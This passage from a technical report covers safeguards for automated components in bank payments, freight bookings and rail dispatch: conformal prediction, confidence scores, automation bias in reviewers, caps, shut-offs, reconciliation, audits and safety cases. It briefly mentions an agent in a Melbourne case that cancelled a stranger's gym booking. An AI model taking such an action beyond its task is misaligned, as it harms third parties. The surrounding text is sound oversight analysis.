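Conformal prediction produces a shortlist of answers and guarantees how often the right one will be on it. It scores how poorly each candidate answer fits, for example as 1 minus the probability that the model gives it. Suppose a bank takes 999 past invoices, calculates this score for the right account on each and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To miss the right account at most 1% of the time, the bank uses the score in position 990 as its cutoff. For a new invoice, the shortlist contains every account that scores no higher than the cutoff.

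The guarantee comes from simple counting. If the new invoice is drawn from the same source as the other 999, its right account is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It will be in one of the first 990 places 99% of the time. In general, with n labelled cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the cutoff is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and:

P(the right answer is on the shortlist) ≥ 1 − α

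This works for any model, although a poor model produces long shortlists. The bank could pay automatically when the shortlist contains exactly one account and refer all other invoices to a person.

The 99% guarantee applies to all invoices together, so the error rate may be higher among automatic payments. Out of 1,000 invoices, about 10 will have a shortlist without the right account. If 800 shortlists contain a single account and all 10 misses are among them, the error rate for automatic payments is 1.25%. The misses may also fall mainly on one small group, such as foreign payments, without breaking the guarantee. *Learn then Test* (2021) describes a related method that directly limits the error rate among the answers a classifier gives. The paper demonstrates the method on a large set of labelled photographs, with a limit of 15% and a 10% chance of exceeding it.

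Guaranteeing a very low miss rate takes a lot of labelled data. With n labelled cases, the method can't usefully guarantee a miss rate below 1 in n + 1, because the cutoff would lie beyond the last case. The bank's limit of one in six million would therefore require about six million labelled payments.

All of these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. If 5% of next month's invoices have a new layout, and the right account never makes the shortlist for them, the shortlist will contain the right account for about 94% of invoices instead of 99%. The method itself does not detect this drop. Dietterich argues more generally that statistical guarantees for learned components apply only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and that errors on other inputs can be arbitrarily large. The guarantees are therefore weakest when a railway is running an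 emergency timetable or a fraudster is choosing the invoices, which may be when the operator most wants them.

### Why good calibration does not find the errors

A confidence score can be good in two ways. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence should be correct. Discrimination means that right answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

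Suppose two agents each make 100 bookings and get 80 right. The first reports 80% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which 20 bookings are wrong. The second reports 99% for every correct booking and 90% for every wrong one. It is badly overconfident about its errors, but it is far better for deciding which cases to refer, because a threshold of 95% would send all 20 wrong bookings to a person and no correct ones.

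Operators can also repair poor calibration more easily than poor discrimination. If only 70% of the labelled answers with a score of 90% are right, ordinary code can replace 90% with 70%. This kind of correction doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't improve discrimination.

Rabanser and colleagues measured both qualities in agents on general assistant (GAIA) and airline customer service (τ-bench) tasks. After each task, they gave the agent the record of its work and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. They measured discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher score. With random scores, this would happen about half the time.

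Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Newer models became better at estimating their overall success rate on GAIA, but not at predicting which tasks they would fail. The researchers suggest that the airline tasks are easier to judge because the agent has fewer possible actions and the simulated customer's replies may reveal a mistake. An agent that prepares payments gets no such reply from the supplier before the money is sent.

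The improvement on the airline tasks started from a low level. According to the captions of the study's detailed charts, all the agents were severely overconfident on these tasks, and for most models a confidence threshold worked no better than referring tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models had a modest ability to pick out their failures, but it was not improving. The airline results for individual models are also uncertain because there were only 26 tasks.

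Rabanser and colleagues asked for self-assessments because they consider this the only method available to people who use the leading models through standard interfaces. That claim seems too strong, since an operator can also treat disagreement between runs or models as a sign of low confidence.

### Referring 1% of the payments

Suppose the hypothetical bank refers the least confident 1% of its 200,000 daily payments, and these 2,000 cases contain 60% of the 10 remaining errors. If the reviewers catch 80% of those 6 errors, they stop 4.8 a day:

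10 − (10 × 0.6 × 0.8) = 5.2

About 5 errors a day, or roughly 1,900 a year, remain after the review. The bank can tolerate 12 a year, so later steps have to reduce the number about 160-fold.

Even so, the review is probably worth its cost. At five minutes per case it takes 167 hours a day, the work of about 22 clerks. At £5 a case it costs £10,000 a day, and it prevents losses of up to £96,000 if the bank could not have recovered the money.

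Both percentages are assumptions, and the bank would have to measure them. A random 1% of payments would contain one error every ten days, so the 60% figure assumes that the confidence scores separate wrong payments from correct ones very well. If the component copies both the name and the account number from the wrong invoice, its confidence may be high because both are clearly printed. Even if reviewers caught every error sent to them, 4 errors a day would still go through without review.

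The 80% figure assumes that reviewers find 6 errors among 2,000 cases, or about 1 in 333, and that they disagree with the component when it is wrong. Psychologists have tested people on both tasks, mostly with medical images.

### When people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

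| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment measured how people respond to simulated suggestions presented as AI advice, so the rates may differ in a real clinic.

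Another pilot study of mammograms, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, found a similar gap. Radiologists were right 78% of the time when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong. Part of this gap may exist because the AI failed on the harder images. More worryingly, adding a person made the result worse. Radiologists who consulted the AI were right 65% of the time, while the AI's suggestions were right 73% of the time.

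A component can also mislead people by failing to report a problem. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection, readers of chest X-rays missed 2.7% of abnormalities without AI, and between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported none. A clerk could likewise miss a problem with a payment that shows a green tick for every check.

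People seem to resist wrong advice better if they commit to an answer first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers of X-rays gave their own interpretation before they saw the AI's. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points, and by 9.6 points among students. When it was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also asked for an answer first, in an identification task. The rate of switching to wrong AI advice was 9.0% in the general public and 3.9% in a sample from the US military academy at West Point. These losses are much smaller than those in the mammogram studies, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the gap to answering first alone. Direct comparisons do support the practice. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research, asking people to decide before they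 see a recommendation reduces over-reliance.

Some evidence suggests that automation bias is weaker in practice than in laboratory studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did tasks from their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. Dratsch's result is hard to reconcile with this, since radiologists read mammograms for a living. A payments clerk who answers for mistakes may well be more careful than an online worker, but a bank shouldn't assume so without testing it.

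### Looking for rare errors

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. People could tell targets from other objects about equally well whether targets were rare or common, but prevalence changed how much evidence they required before reporting one. The effect did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, possibly because journals favoured striking results, so the true effect could be somewhat smaller than the average.

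Immediate feedback made the shift larger, probably because people who are repeatedly told there was nothing to find come to expect nothing. Payment reviewers get much less feedback, since a complaint may take three weeks to arrive, and this might protect them a little. But the errors they look for are rarer than most of the targets in these experiments. Few of the studies went below 1%, and the rate for the bank's reviewers is 0.3%.

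Comparing two account numbers is also easier than searching a blurred image for a faint shape. An 80% catch rate seems possible if the clerk knows exactly which documents to compare, but optimistic if the clerk only glances over a completed payment form for anything odd. If the reviewers matched the 45.5% that the very experienced radiologists managed when given wrong advice, they would stop 2.7 errors a day and leave 7.3.

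### Adding a second person

Banks often require one person to prepare a large payment and another to approve it. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested how much a second checker adds. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, which appeared in 10% of them. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two.

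In the first experiment, with 60 participants, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and teams found 71%. Two people searching independently at the solo rate would be expected to find about 64%, so inspectors do not appear to have searched less carefully because a colleague was also checking. Teams also raised nearly twice as many false alarms, but these were rare, at 3 per 320 images.

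In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first but actually followed a script, which was perfect for three quarters of the session and then missed every target. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. They did not find significantly fewer of the unmarked targets, and teams still found 67%. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. In earlier research where participants had other tasks at the same time, second checkers who saw a reliable partner's results checked much less. A busy payments office is probably more like that situation.

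If one reviewer catches 40% of the 6 referred errors and a pair catches 71%, adding the second person reduces the bank's remaining errors from 7.6 to 5.7 a day. But when a learned component prepares the payment and a clerk approves it, only one person has judged the payment, even though the form still shows a preparer and an approver. To keep the original protection, which also guards against a dishonest employee, the bank needs either two human approvers or one who works from the invoice without relying on the component's answer.

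A train dispatcher who confirms a proposed timetable also works alone, but in a very different situation.

| | Approver of a large payment | Dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Often hours, until the bank's daily cut-off | Minutes at most |
| Evidence of an error | Often outside the instruction, in an invoice or a supplier record | Mostly on the screen, in the trains' positions and the planned conflicts |
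| Result of doing nothing | The payment waits | The existing plan continues |
| Result of accepting a bad proposal | Money leaves and may not return | Trains lose time, but the interlocking still prevents a collision |
| When the error becomes visible | Days or weeks later | Usually the same day |

The dispatcher has less time than the approver but quickly learns which recommendations to distrust. The approver may never find out that a payment was wrong, because the complaint goes to another department. One person's approval is therefore much weaker evidence that a payment is right than that a timetable is workable.

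### What a reviewer needs to see

To judge independently, the reviewer needs to see the original evidence before the component's answer. For a payment, this means the invoice, the purchase order and a supplier record that staff have confirmed by telephone. The reviewer types the account number from these documents, and ordinary code compares it with the component's version. This takes longer than clicking "approve", but a wrong number can't mislead a reviewer who hasn't seen it. For a shipment, the reviewer needs the customer's whole email, because a summary by the same model might make the same mistake, such as describing a price enquiry as an order. A dispatcher needs the live positions of both trains, the platform restrictions that the program used and the time of its last data update.

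According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, and they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the invoice line that contains the account number makes checking easy, but a fluent paragraph about why the payment is correct does not. If the invoice contains two account numbers, the screen should mark both, since highlighting only the one the AI chose would draw the reviewer's eye away from the other.

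Rejecting a case must also be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants doing an annotation task corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. A clerk who can approve with one click but has to fill in a form to reject will probably approve too many cases, especially with 90 to finish in a shift.

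The wording of a warning may matter too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of cells with the help of an AI that was wrong about one type of image. Participants who were told nothing misclassified 29% of these images. The rate was 20% among those told that the AI was 80% correct and 13% among those told that it was 20% wrong, although the two warnings give the same information. An accurate notice for the bank's queue would state that about 1 case in 333 is wrong, which might reassure reviewers more than it warns them.

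Airports insert fake weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert, and a bank could plant false payments in the review queue. The evidence that this improves detection is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed targets, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though these also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did no better than having two people read each image.

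Planted payments are still useful for measuring how many errors reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 80 out of 100, their true catch rate for such errors is probably between 71% and 87%. The bank should plant them sparingly. A hundred in one day would raise the share of wrong cases from 0.3% to about 5%, and reviewers who find errors that often are likely to look harder.

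## Limiting, detecting and undoing errors in operation

About five misrouted payments a day get past the bank's fixed checks and its reviewers. If somebody notices the error while the payment is still in the bank's own queue, a clerk can delete it, but after settlement the bank can only ask for the money back.

### Safe states and what to automate first

Each operation has its own safe state. A dispatcher can stop a train, a warehouse can hold a shipment and a bank can delay a payment. All three have drawbacks, because the stopped train blocks the track, chilled goods spoil and a late salary may leave someone unable to pay rent. Dietterich calls this safe state the minimum risk condition and chooses it before setting the safety requirements.

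A settled payment has no safe state. In lrytas.lt's *Ne ten pervedėte pinigus?* (2026), a manager at the Lithuanian bank Urbo explains that most payments are now instant and that neither bank can return the money without the recipient's consent. Getting consent through another bank can take a couple of weeks, and longer for a foreign payment. In Britain, according to Nationwide's *I’ve paid the wrong account*, the recipient's bank has 18 working days to respond, and there is no guarantee that the money will be recovered.

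The chance of recovery also falls with time, and Australia's rules for consumers' mistaken payments reflect this. According to AFCA, the country's financial ombudsman, a customer who reports a genuine mistake within 10 business days gets the money back if it is still in the recipient's account. If the report comes later, but within seven months, the recipient has 10 business days to show a right to the money. After seven months, the recipient has to agree to return it. ASIC, the regulator, explains in its *Review of the ePayments Code* (2021) that returning the money may do the recipient more harm as time passes. A customer who learns of the mistake from a supplier's reminder three weeks later would be too late for the simplest procedure.

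Operators could first automate the actions that are easiest to undo. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether a later action can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. A bank could start with reading invoices and drafting payments because, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out, an action that leaves the outside world unchanged never needs reversing. It might then automate transfers between a customer's own accounts, then payments to accounts that staff have confirmed, and finally instant payments to unfamiliar accounts. A freight company can start with quotations, move on to reservations that it can still cancel, and only then let the component send out lorries. A railway can start with timetables months ahead, when a double-booked platform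 takes a few minutes of office work to fix.

Some actions are less reversible than they look. The agent in the Melbourne case could not restore the stranger's place on the waiting list, even though cancelling a gym booking seems easy to undo by booking again.

### Trial running, gradual release and caps

Running a component in shadow mode, while staff or the old program keep doing the work, exposes missing data feeds, unexpected formats and a mix of payments that differs from the test set. The operator pays for two processes and for the time to compare them. If the component and the clerks make the same mistake, the comparison won't reveal it. Shadow mode is less informative for train dispatching, because each decision changes the traffic the next one must handle, and during the trial the trains follow the dispatcher's decisions rather than the component's.

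Gradual release gives the component only a small share of the real work at first. If the bank starts with 1% of its payments, the component makes about 2 errors a day instead of 200, and staff can check all 2,000 payments by hand. Over five days they should find about 10 errors, so 20 would be a clear warning. The checking takes about 22 clerks, and releasing the component gradually postpones the savings that justified the project. The 2,000 payments have to be a random sample, because if the bank picks only easy ones, the first stage will look better than the later ones.

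A software release can accidentally reach only some of the servers it was meant for. By 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital had installed new code on seven of its eight servers. According to *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, which quotes the findings of the SEC, the American securities regulator, the seven servers worked correctly that day. On the eighth, a reused setting switched on old code that kept sending orders without counting the ones already filled. The SEC found that Knight sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

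Knight's error came from a conventional bug, but the same protection would apply to a learned component. A cap on value or rate limits the damage even if nobody knows the cause. Knight had no cap on its total exposure that would have stopped the orders automatically. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer with $81 trillion instead of $280, but corrected the error before any money left the bank, according to WTOP News' *Bank Error in Your Favor* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

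A cap on each payment is not enough by itself. The largest possible loss is:

cap per payment × payments per minute × minutes until somebody stops the component

The hypothetical bank handles about 140 payments a minute. If each were capped at £5,000, a component that went badly wrong could still misdirect £14 million in 20 minutes. A second cap, on total payments to unfamiliar accounts, would limit the loss on those accounts to £250,000 an hour. The bank also needs a daily cap for each payee, or an agent could get around the £5,000 limit by splitting a payment. Caps delay legitimate payments at busy times, such as the end of the month, and don't catch a misrouted payment that is below every limit.

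### Holding, stopping and falling back

An action stays reversible for longer if the system delays committing it. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system in which an agent prepares a whole task, including any external messages or payments, but releases nothing until a program has validated all the steps together. This check can catch a payment that looked reasonable when the agent prepared it but conflicts with a later step.

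The bank has to hold the payment in its own queue. eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022), which sets the rules for the US central bank's instant payment system, requires the recipient's bank to pay out immediately after accepting a payment. It also bars the sender from requesting execution on a later day unless the central bank has agreed in writing.

Delaying a payment is useful only if someone checks it in the meantime. Mondaq's *Five Best Practices To Prevent Wire Transfer Pitfalls* recommends telling the payee the intended amount before an unusual payment. The notice could also give the last digits of the account number, since only the payee would recognise an old account. This check delays the payment, so it suits an invoice due next week better than an urgent payment.

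An automatic shut-off stops the component when a measurement passes a limit. The South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb lacked one in February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades* reports that staff who were paying small cash prizes to customers entered "BTC" instead of "won" for 249 people. They credited 620,000 bitcoin, over 12 times what the exchange held, according to Financial News (2026). By the company's timeline, given in Bloomingbit's *Bithumb*, the exchange noticed the error after 20 minutes, began blocking accounts after 35 and finished after 40.

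Bithumb recovered 99.7% of the 620,000 bitcoin involved in its accounting error, because most of it had never left the exchange's own ledger. But the missing 1,788 bitcoin were worth roughly 160 billion won (about $100 million) at that day's price. The exchange also paid users about 2.5 billion won in compensation (The Korea Times, 2026). In August, a court was still ordering a customer to repay money from selling the bitcoin (Le, 2026, *Bithumb Wins Court Rulings Over 620,000 BTC Accounting Error*).

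Inspectors then found that three of the country's five main exchanges compared their ledgers with their actual holdings only once every 24 hours. The Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) requires a comparison every five minutes and an automatic shut-off for large mismatches.

The shut-off should be automatic, because staff may miss or ignore a warning. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the problem before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. At the hypothetical bank, the fixed checks normally hold about 50 payments an hour. The bank could set the shut-off to trip at 100 an hour, which would almost never happen by chance but would stop a component that suddenly began producing invalid account numbers. False alarms matter because the bank can tolerate a stoppage of only four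 hours, and an alarm that takes an hour to clear uses a quarter of that.

Once the component has stopped, something else has to do its work. A dispatcher can carry on with the existing timetable. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a driverless train that loses its laser sensor and continues on cameras alone, at lower speed and with more distance to obstacles. Replacing the component is harder for the bank, because a clerk who takes five minutes per payment prepares about 90 in a shift, and doing the work by hand would take about 2,200 clerks. The bank therefore has to keep its old payment program working and decide in advance which payments go first. It pays for a program that it hardly uses, and it should run real work through it from time to time to check that it still works.

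### Reconciliation and compensating actions

Reconciliation compares what happened with a separate record. A bank can compare payments with purchase orders, a freight company can compare bookings with warehouse scans, and a railway can compare planned platforms with the ones trains used. This catches duplicated, missing and invented items, which often can't be seen in a single record. Staff have to spend time checking mismatches, many of which are only differences in timing, such as a payment that leaves on Friday and appears in the other record on Monday.

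444.hu's *Duplán vontak le pénzt vásárlásoknál egyes OTP-s ügyfeleknél* (2026) reports a typical case, in which the Hungarian bank OTP charged some customers twice for purchases made on 29 October 2026 and was correcting the entries on 2 November. OTP presumably needed nobody's consent to correct them, because the duplicate charges were to its own customers' accounts. Even so, the news site Telex had heard from affected readers before it asked the bank about the charges.

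The bank must check its payments against an independent record. If it compares them with its bank statement, a payment to a supplier's old account will match, because the statement shows the same wrong account number.

A compensating action reverses the effect of an earlier one. Database researchers developed the idea in the 1980s for what they called sagas, which are long tasks made of small steps, each with an action that cancels it. A booking agent might create a shipment record, reserve lorry space and instruct the driver. If the customer turns out to have asked only for a price, the program recalls the driver, releases the space and cancels the record, in that order. If the driver has already left, the company still pays for the trip.

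Using a language model to write the compensating actions is risky. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a model for the details needed to reverse a step, because the model can invent them. *POLAR* (2026) argues that people should be able to inspect how an action would be undone before the agent takes it. Few systems meet that standard. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

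Reversals can go wrong in the same way as payments. If the connection drops during a refund, an agent may send it twice. *Agent libOS* (2026) explains that a log on the operator's computer can't prevent this, because it may not show whether the other party carried out the request. The refund therefore needs its own idempotency key, which the other party's system has to recognise.

Undoing an error may require the cooperation of other people, who may refuse. In 2020, Citibank meant to pay interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them the whole outstanding balance of the loan, even though three people had reviewed the payment. It noticed the next day. Lenders who had received about $500 million kept the money. A court sided with them, but an appeal court reversed the decision. Many banks have since added clauses to their loan contracts that oblige recipients to return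 mistaken payments, as Mondaq explains. Agreeing on this in advance makes a mistaken payment easier to reverse.

### Watching a component that raises no alarm

Most model errors produce no warning, so the operator has to look for them. The most direct way is a sampled audit, in which staff check randomly chosen cases against the original evidence. Suppose the component usually gets 1 payment in 1,000 wrong and an auditor checks 1,000 a day. The auditor expects to find one error on a normal day and two if the error rate has doubled. An alarm set to go off at four or more errors would do so on about 2% of normal days, but on only 14% of days after the rate doubled.

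Larger samples separate the two rates better. Among 9,200 payments, the auditor expects about 9 errors at the usual rate and 18 at the doubled rate. If the alarm is set at 15, the chance of a false alarm is just under 5% and the chance of noticing the doubling is about 80%. The number of cases grows as errors get rarer:

| Usual error rate | Cases to audit | Time at 1,000 a day | Cost at £5 each |
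|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 920 | 1 day | £4,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,200 | 9 days | £46,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,000 | 3 months | £460,000 |
| 5.2 in 200,000, after checks and review | 354,000 | 1 year | £1.8 million |

An audit can monitor the component itself, but it is too slow and expensive for monitoring the few errors that get past every safeguard. Audits can be more efficient if they sample risky groups, such as foreign payments, more heavily and count them separately, as CUBICS does for driving conditions.

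Repeated audits also produce repeated false alarms. If each weekly audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the bank would have two or three a year on average. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. The method needs fewer human checks because a program labels most cases and the human labels are used to correct for its mistakes. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the method may still miss a real change.

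Drift tests need no right answers at all. They compare recent inputs with the training data, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) names the population stability index (PSI) as a popular one:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

The earlier example of the bank that won an exporter as a customer shows how misleading the population stability index (PSI) can be. Foreign payments rose from 0.2% to 2% of the total, and repeat payments fell from 94% to 92.2%. The PSI for this change is only 0.04, and a common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable. But the failure rate more than quadrupled, because nearly all the change was in the group that the component handled worst.

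False alarms are also common. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that methods of this kind raise them when the inputs change harmlessly, and favours tracking how often models disagree. A bank that already runs two models can do this without adding another. Neither method is likely to notice when a supplier changes banks but keeps the same invoice layout.

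Detectors for single unusual inputs have a similar weakness. Dietterich describes an experiment in which a neural network learned six of the ten categories in a set of small pictures. It placed many pictures from the other four among the six it had learned, so nothing marked them as new. The National Academies add that developers can test such a detector only on novelties they have thought of, and can't check before deployment whether these resemble the ones that will occur.

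Using reconciliation breaks (mismatches between the two records) as a signal adds less work because staff have to investigate them anyway. A sudden rise in mismatches from one supplier may reveal a new invoice layout within a day.

Dietterich also recommends counting near misses, which reveal new kinds of failure before they do harm. Some near misses never appear in the records. In his example, a pedestrian jumps out of the way of an automated car, and the car then records that it kept the required two metres. A dispatcher who moves a train to another platform without reporting it hides a scheduling error in the same way. The operator needs to record these corrections, preferably with one click, since a busy dispatcher won't fill in a form.

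### When the supplier changes the model

When a supplier updates a component, the failure rate measured earlier no longer applies, because the operator tested the old version. The operator should therefore repeat the trial run and the gradual release. It should do the same after retraining its own model. The National Academies consider such retraining necessary wherever new situations keep appearing.

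A new version of the model can change other figures too. The confidence threshold may send the wrong cases to reviewers, and the new version may make more of the same errors as the bank's second model. The fixed checks still reject the same outputs, but they may no longer stop 95% of the errors, because the new version may produce fewer invalid outputs and more that are valid but wrong.

Running the old and new versions on the same saved cases reduces the number of results staff must check. Suppose the old version got 10 of 10,000 payments wrong, and the two versions disagree on 14. Staff need to check only those 14. If the new version is right on 6 and the old one on 8, the new version makes 12 errors. The increase from 10 to 12 could easily be chance, but the 8 new errors are still worth examining closely, because one may be a kind of failure that the safeguards were never designed for.

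The bank should ask its supplier for notice of updates and for the right to keep the old version while it tests. It can also send the same 200 saved requests every morning. If one or two answers usually change and 20 change one day, something has probably changed at the supplier. The check costs little, but it detects only changes that affect those requests.

### The payment example: 190 a year against a limit of 12

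Suppose the hypothetical bank reconciles its payments the same day and recovers 90% of the misrouted ones that remain. The whole chain then looks like this:

| After this stage | Errors a day | Errors a year |
|---|---|---|
| Learned component | 200 | 73,000 |
| Fixed checks stop 95% | 10 | 3,650 |
| Human review stops 48% | 5.2 | 1,898 |
| Reconciliation recovers 90% | 0.52 | 190 |
| The bank's limit | 0.03 | 12 |

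The bank is still about 16 times over its limit. At £20,000 each, 190 losses would cost £3.8 million a year, while the board accepts £240,000. To close the gap by improving only one part, the bank would need one of the following:

| Part | Now | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Component's error rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Share stopped by fixed checks | 95% | 99.7% |
| Share stopped by human review | 48% | 96.7% |
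| Share recovered after reconciliation | 90% | 99.4% |

Better reviewers can't reduce errors enough, because only 60% of the remaining errors reach them. More fixed checks of the same kind won't help much either, since the wrong payments that get past the existing checks are all valid. Recovering 99.4% after settlement looks unrealistic when a stranger has to agree to return the money. Even 90% may be optimistic. In a survey by a payments firm, reported in loveMONEY's *Paid the wrong person or bank account?*, 28% of people who had misdirected a payment never got it back. These were consumers who had sent £118 on average, so the figure is only a rough guide for a bank.

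The most promising change is to move the reconciliation before settlement, when the bank can stop a payment without anyone's consent. The bank could hold each payment for a day, compare the account with a supplier record that staff have confirmed by telephone, and notify the supplier. If this stopped 94% of the 5.2 errors a day and the bank still recovered 90% of the rest, about 11 losses a year would remain. Alternatively, the bank could keep large payments out of the automatic process to reduce the average loss. With 190 losses a year, it would meet the board's limit if the average fell from £20,000 to about £1,260.

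The figure of 11 comes from multiplying the rates at which errors get through, which probably makes the system look safer than it is. Suppose that 80% of errors are easy and every safeguard catches them, while the other 20% are hard and each safeguard catches half. Tested alone, each safeguard catches 90% of errors. Two in a row let through 5% and three let through 2.5%, because only hard errors get past the first. Multiplying the rates would give 1% and 0.1%.

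The bank's 90% recovery rate has the same weakness. If one in ten of the errors that reach reconciliation involves an out-of-date supplier record, the comparison will miss that tenth. Even if the bank recovers 90% of the others, it loses about 360 payments a year instead of 190.

To avoid this mistake, the bank has to measure each safeguard on errors that got past the earlier ones. It can collect past errors that both the fixed checks and the reviewers missed, and plant similar ones in a test copy of the system. If a safeguard stopped all 50 such errors, the rule of three would support a catch rate of at least 94%. Supporting a rate of 99.4% would take about 475 errors, all of them stopped.

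## Showing that the risk is controlled and deciding who bears the loss

The hypothetical bank's figure of 190 unrecovered payments a year depends on a series of measurements and assumptions, and a board, auditor or regulator must be able to follow them and find the weak points. Railway engineers set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Banks use different documents for much the same purpose.

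### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the schedule never gives one platform to two trains at once". The evidence might be a test in which engineers tried to store 500 overlapping bookings and the database rejected them all. The safety case also needs an argument that this evidence supports the claim. Here, the engineers would have to show that the 500 bookings cover every kind of overlap, and that no program can change the schedule without going through the database. If dispatchers can also assign platforms through a separate emergency tool, the claim is false even though the test was sound.

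A good safety case also lists the doubts that remain. One doubt here is that a wrong cancellation would trigger the database's exemption for cancelled trains. The reader can then accept the doubt, ask for more evidence or insist on a narrower claim.

Calling a system "acceptably" safe requires a limit on its risk. The National Academies define safety as a risk below the level that society tolerates in a particular context, and want engineers, companies, regulators and the public to discuss that level together. They cite UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, as a good example of safety cases in use. It requires developers to support every claim with evidence and reasoning, and to keep the case up to date.

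### A safety case for platform assignments

Suppose a learned component proposes platforms at a station, a database checks them, a dispatcher confirms them and an interlocking controls the signals. The main claim might be: "With this track layout and this version of the model, the component does not raise the risk of an accident above the tolerable level and causes at most 300 minutes of delay a month." Five smaller claims could support it.

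| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The component can set a route only through the interlocking | Network diagrams, login permissions and a test with conflicting route requests | A later software change may add another connection |
| No train goes to a platform that is too short for it | A fixed check on train length, tested with trains that do not fit | An operator may add coaches without updating the record |
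| Platform errors cause at most 300 minutes of delay a month | A count of errors during a month's trial | The month may have been unusually quiet |
| Dispatchers can manage without the component | A planned shut-down on a busy afternoon | Dispatchers may lose practice over the years |
| The evidence still applies | A change log and a daily replay of saved requests | The supplier may change the model in a way the replay misses |

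The argument relies on the interlocking's own safety case for collisions, so the trial only has to measure delay. If the railway also used the component to judge whether a track was clear, the argument would fail, and a month's trial would be far too short.

The second claim is needed because an interlocking does not normally check whether every door of a train will stop beside the platform. The component can also affect safety indirectly. Each double booking may bring a train to a red signal, and drivers occasionally pass red signals by mistake. A last-minute platform change can send a crowd running over a footbridge. A safety case that relied only on the interlocking would miss all three risks.

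For the third claim, the earlier example allowed 20 errors a month, at 15 minutes of delay each. If the trial finds 12, the railway can be 95% confident that the long-run average is below 19.4 a month, just inside the limit. With 13 errors, that upper bound rises to 20.7, so the trial no longer supports the claim, even though 13 is well below 20. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If eight of the 12 happened on one snowy afternoon, they probably weren't independent, and one such afternoon is little evidence of how many errors to expect in snow.

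Safety cases can be biased because the people who write them usually want the system approved. A British Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. An outsider whose job is to question the case can reduce this bias. Under EU rules, a company that changes a railway system judges whether the change is significant for safety. If it is, an independent body must assess the risk analysis.

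### Technical standards in late 2026

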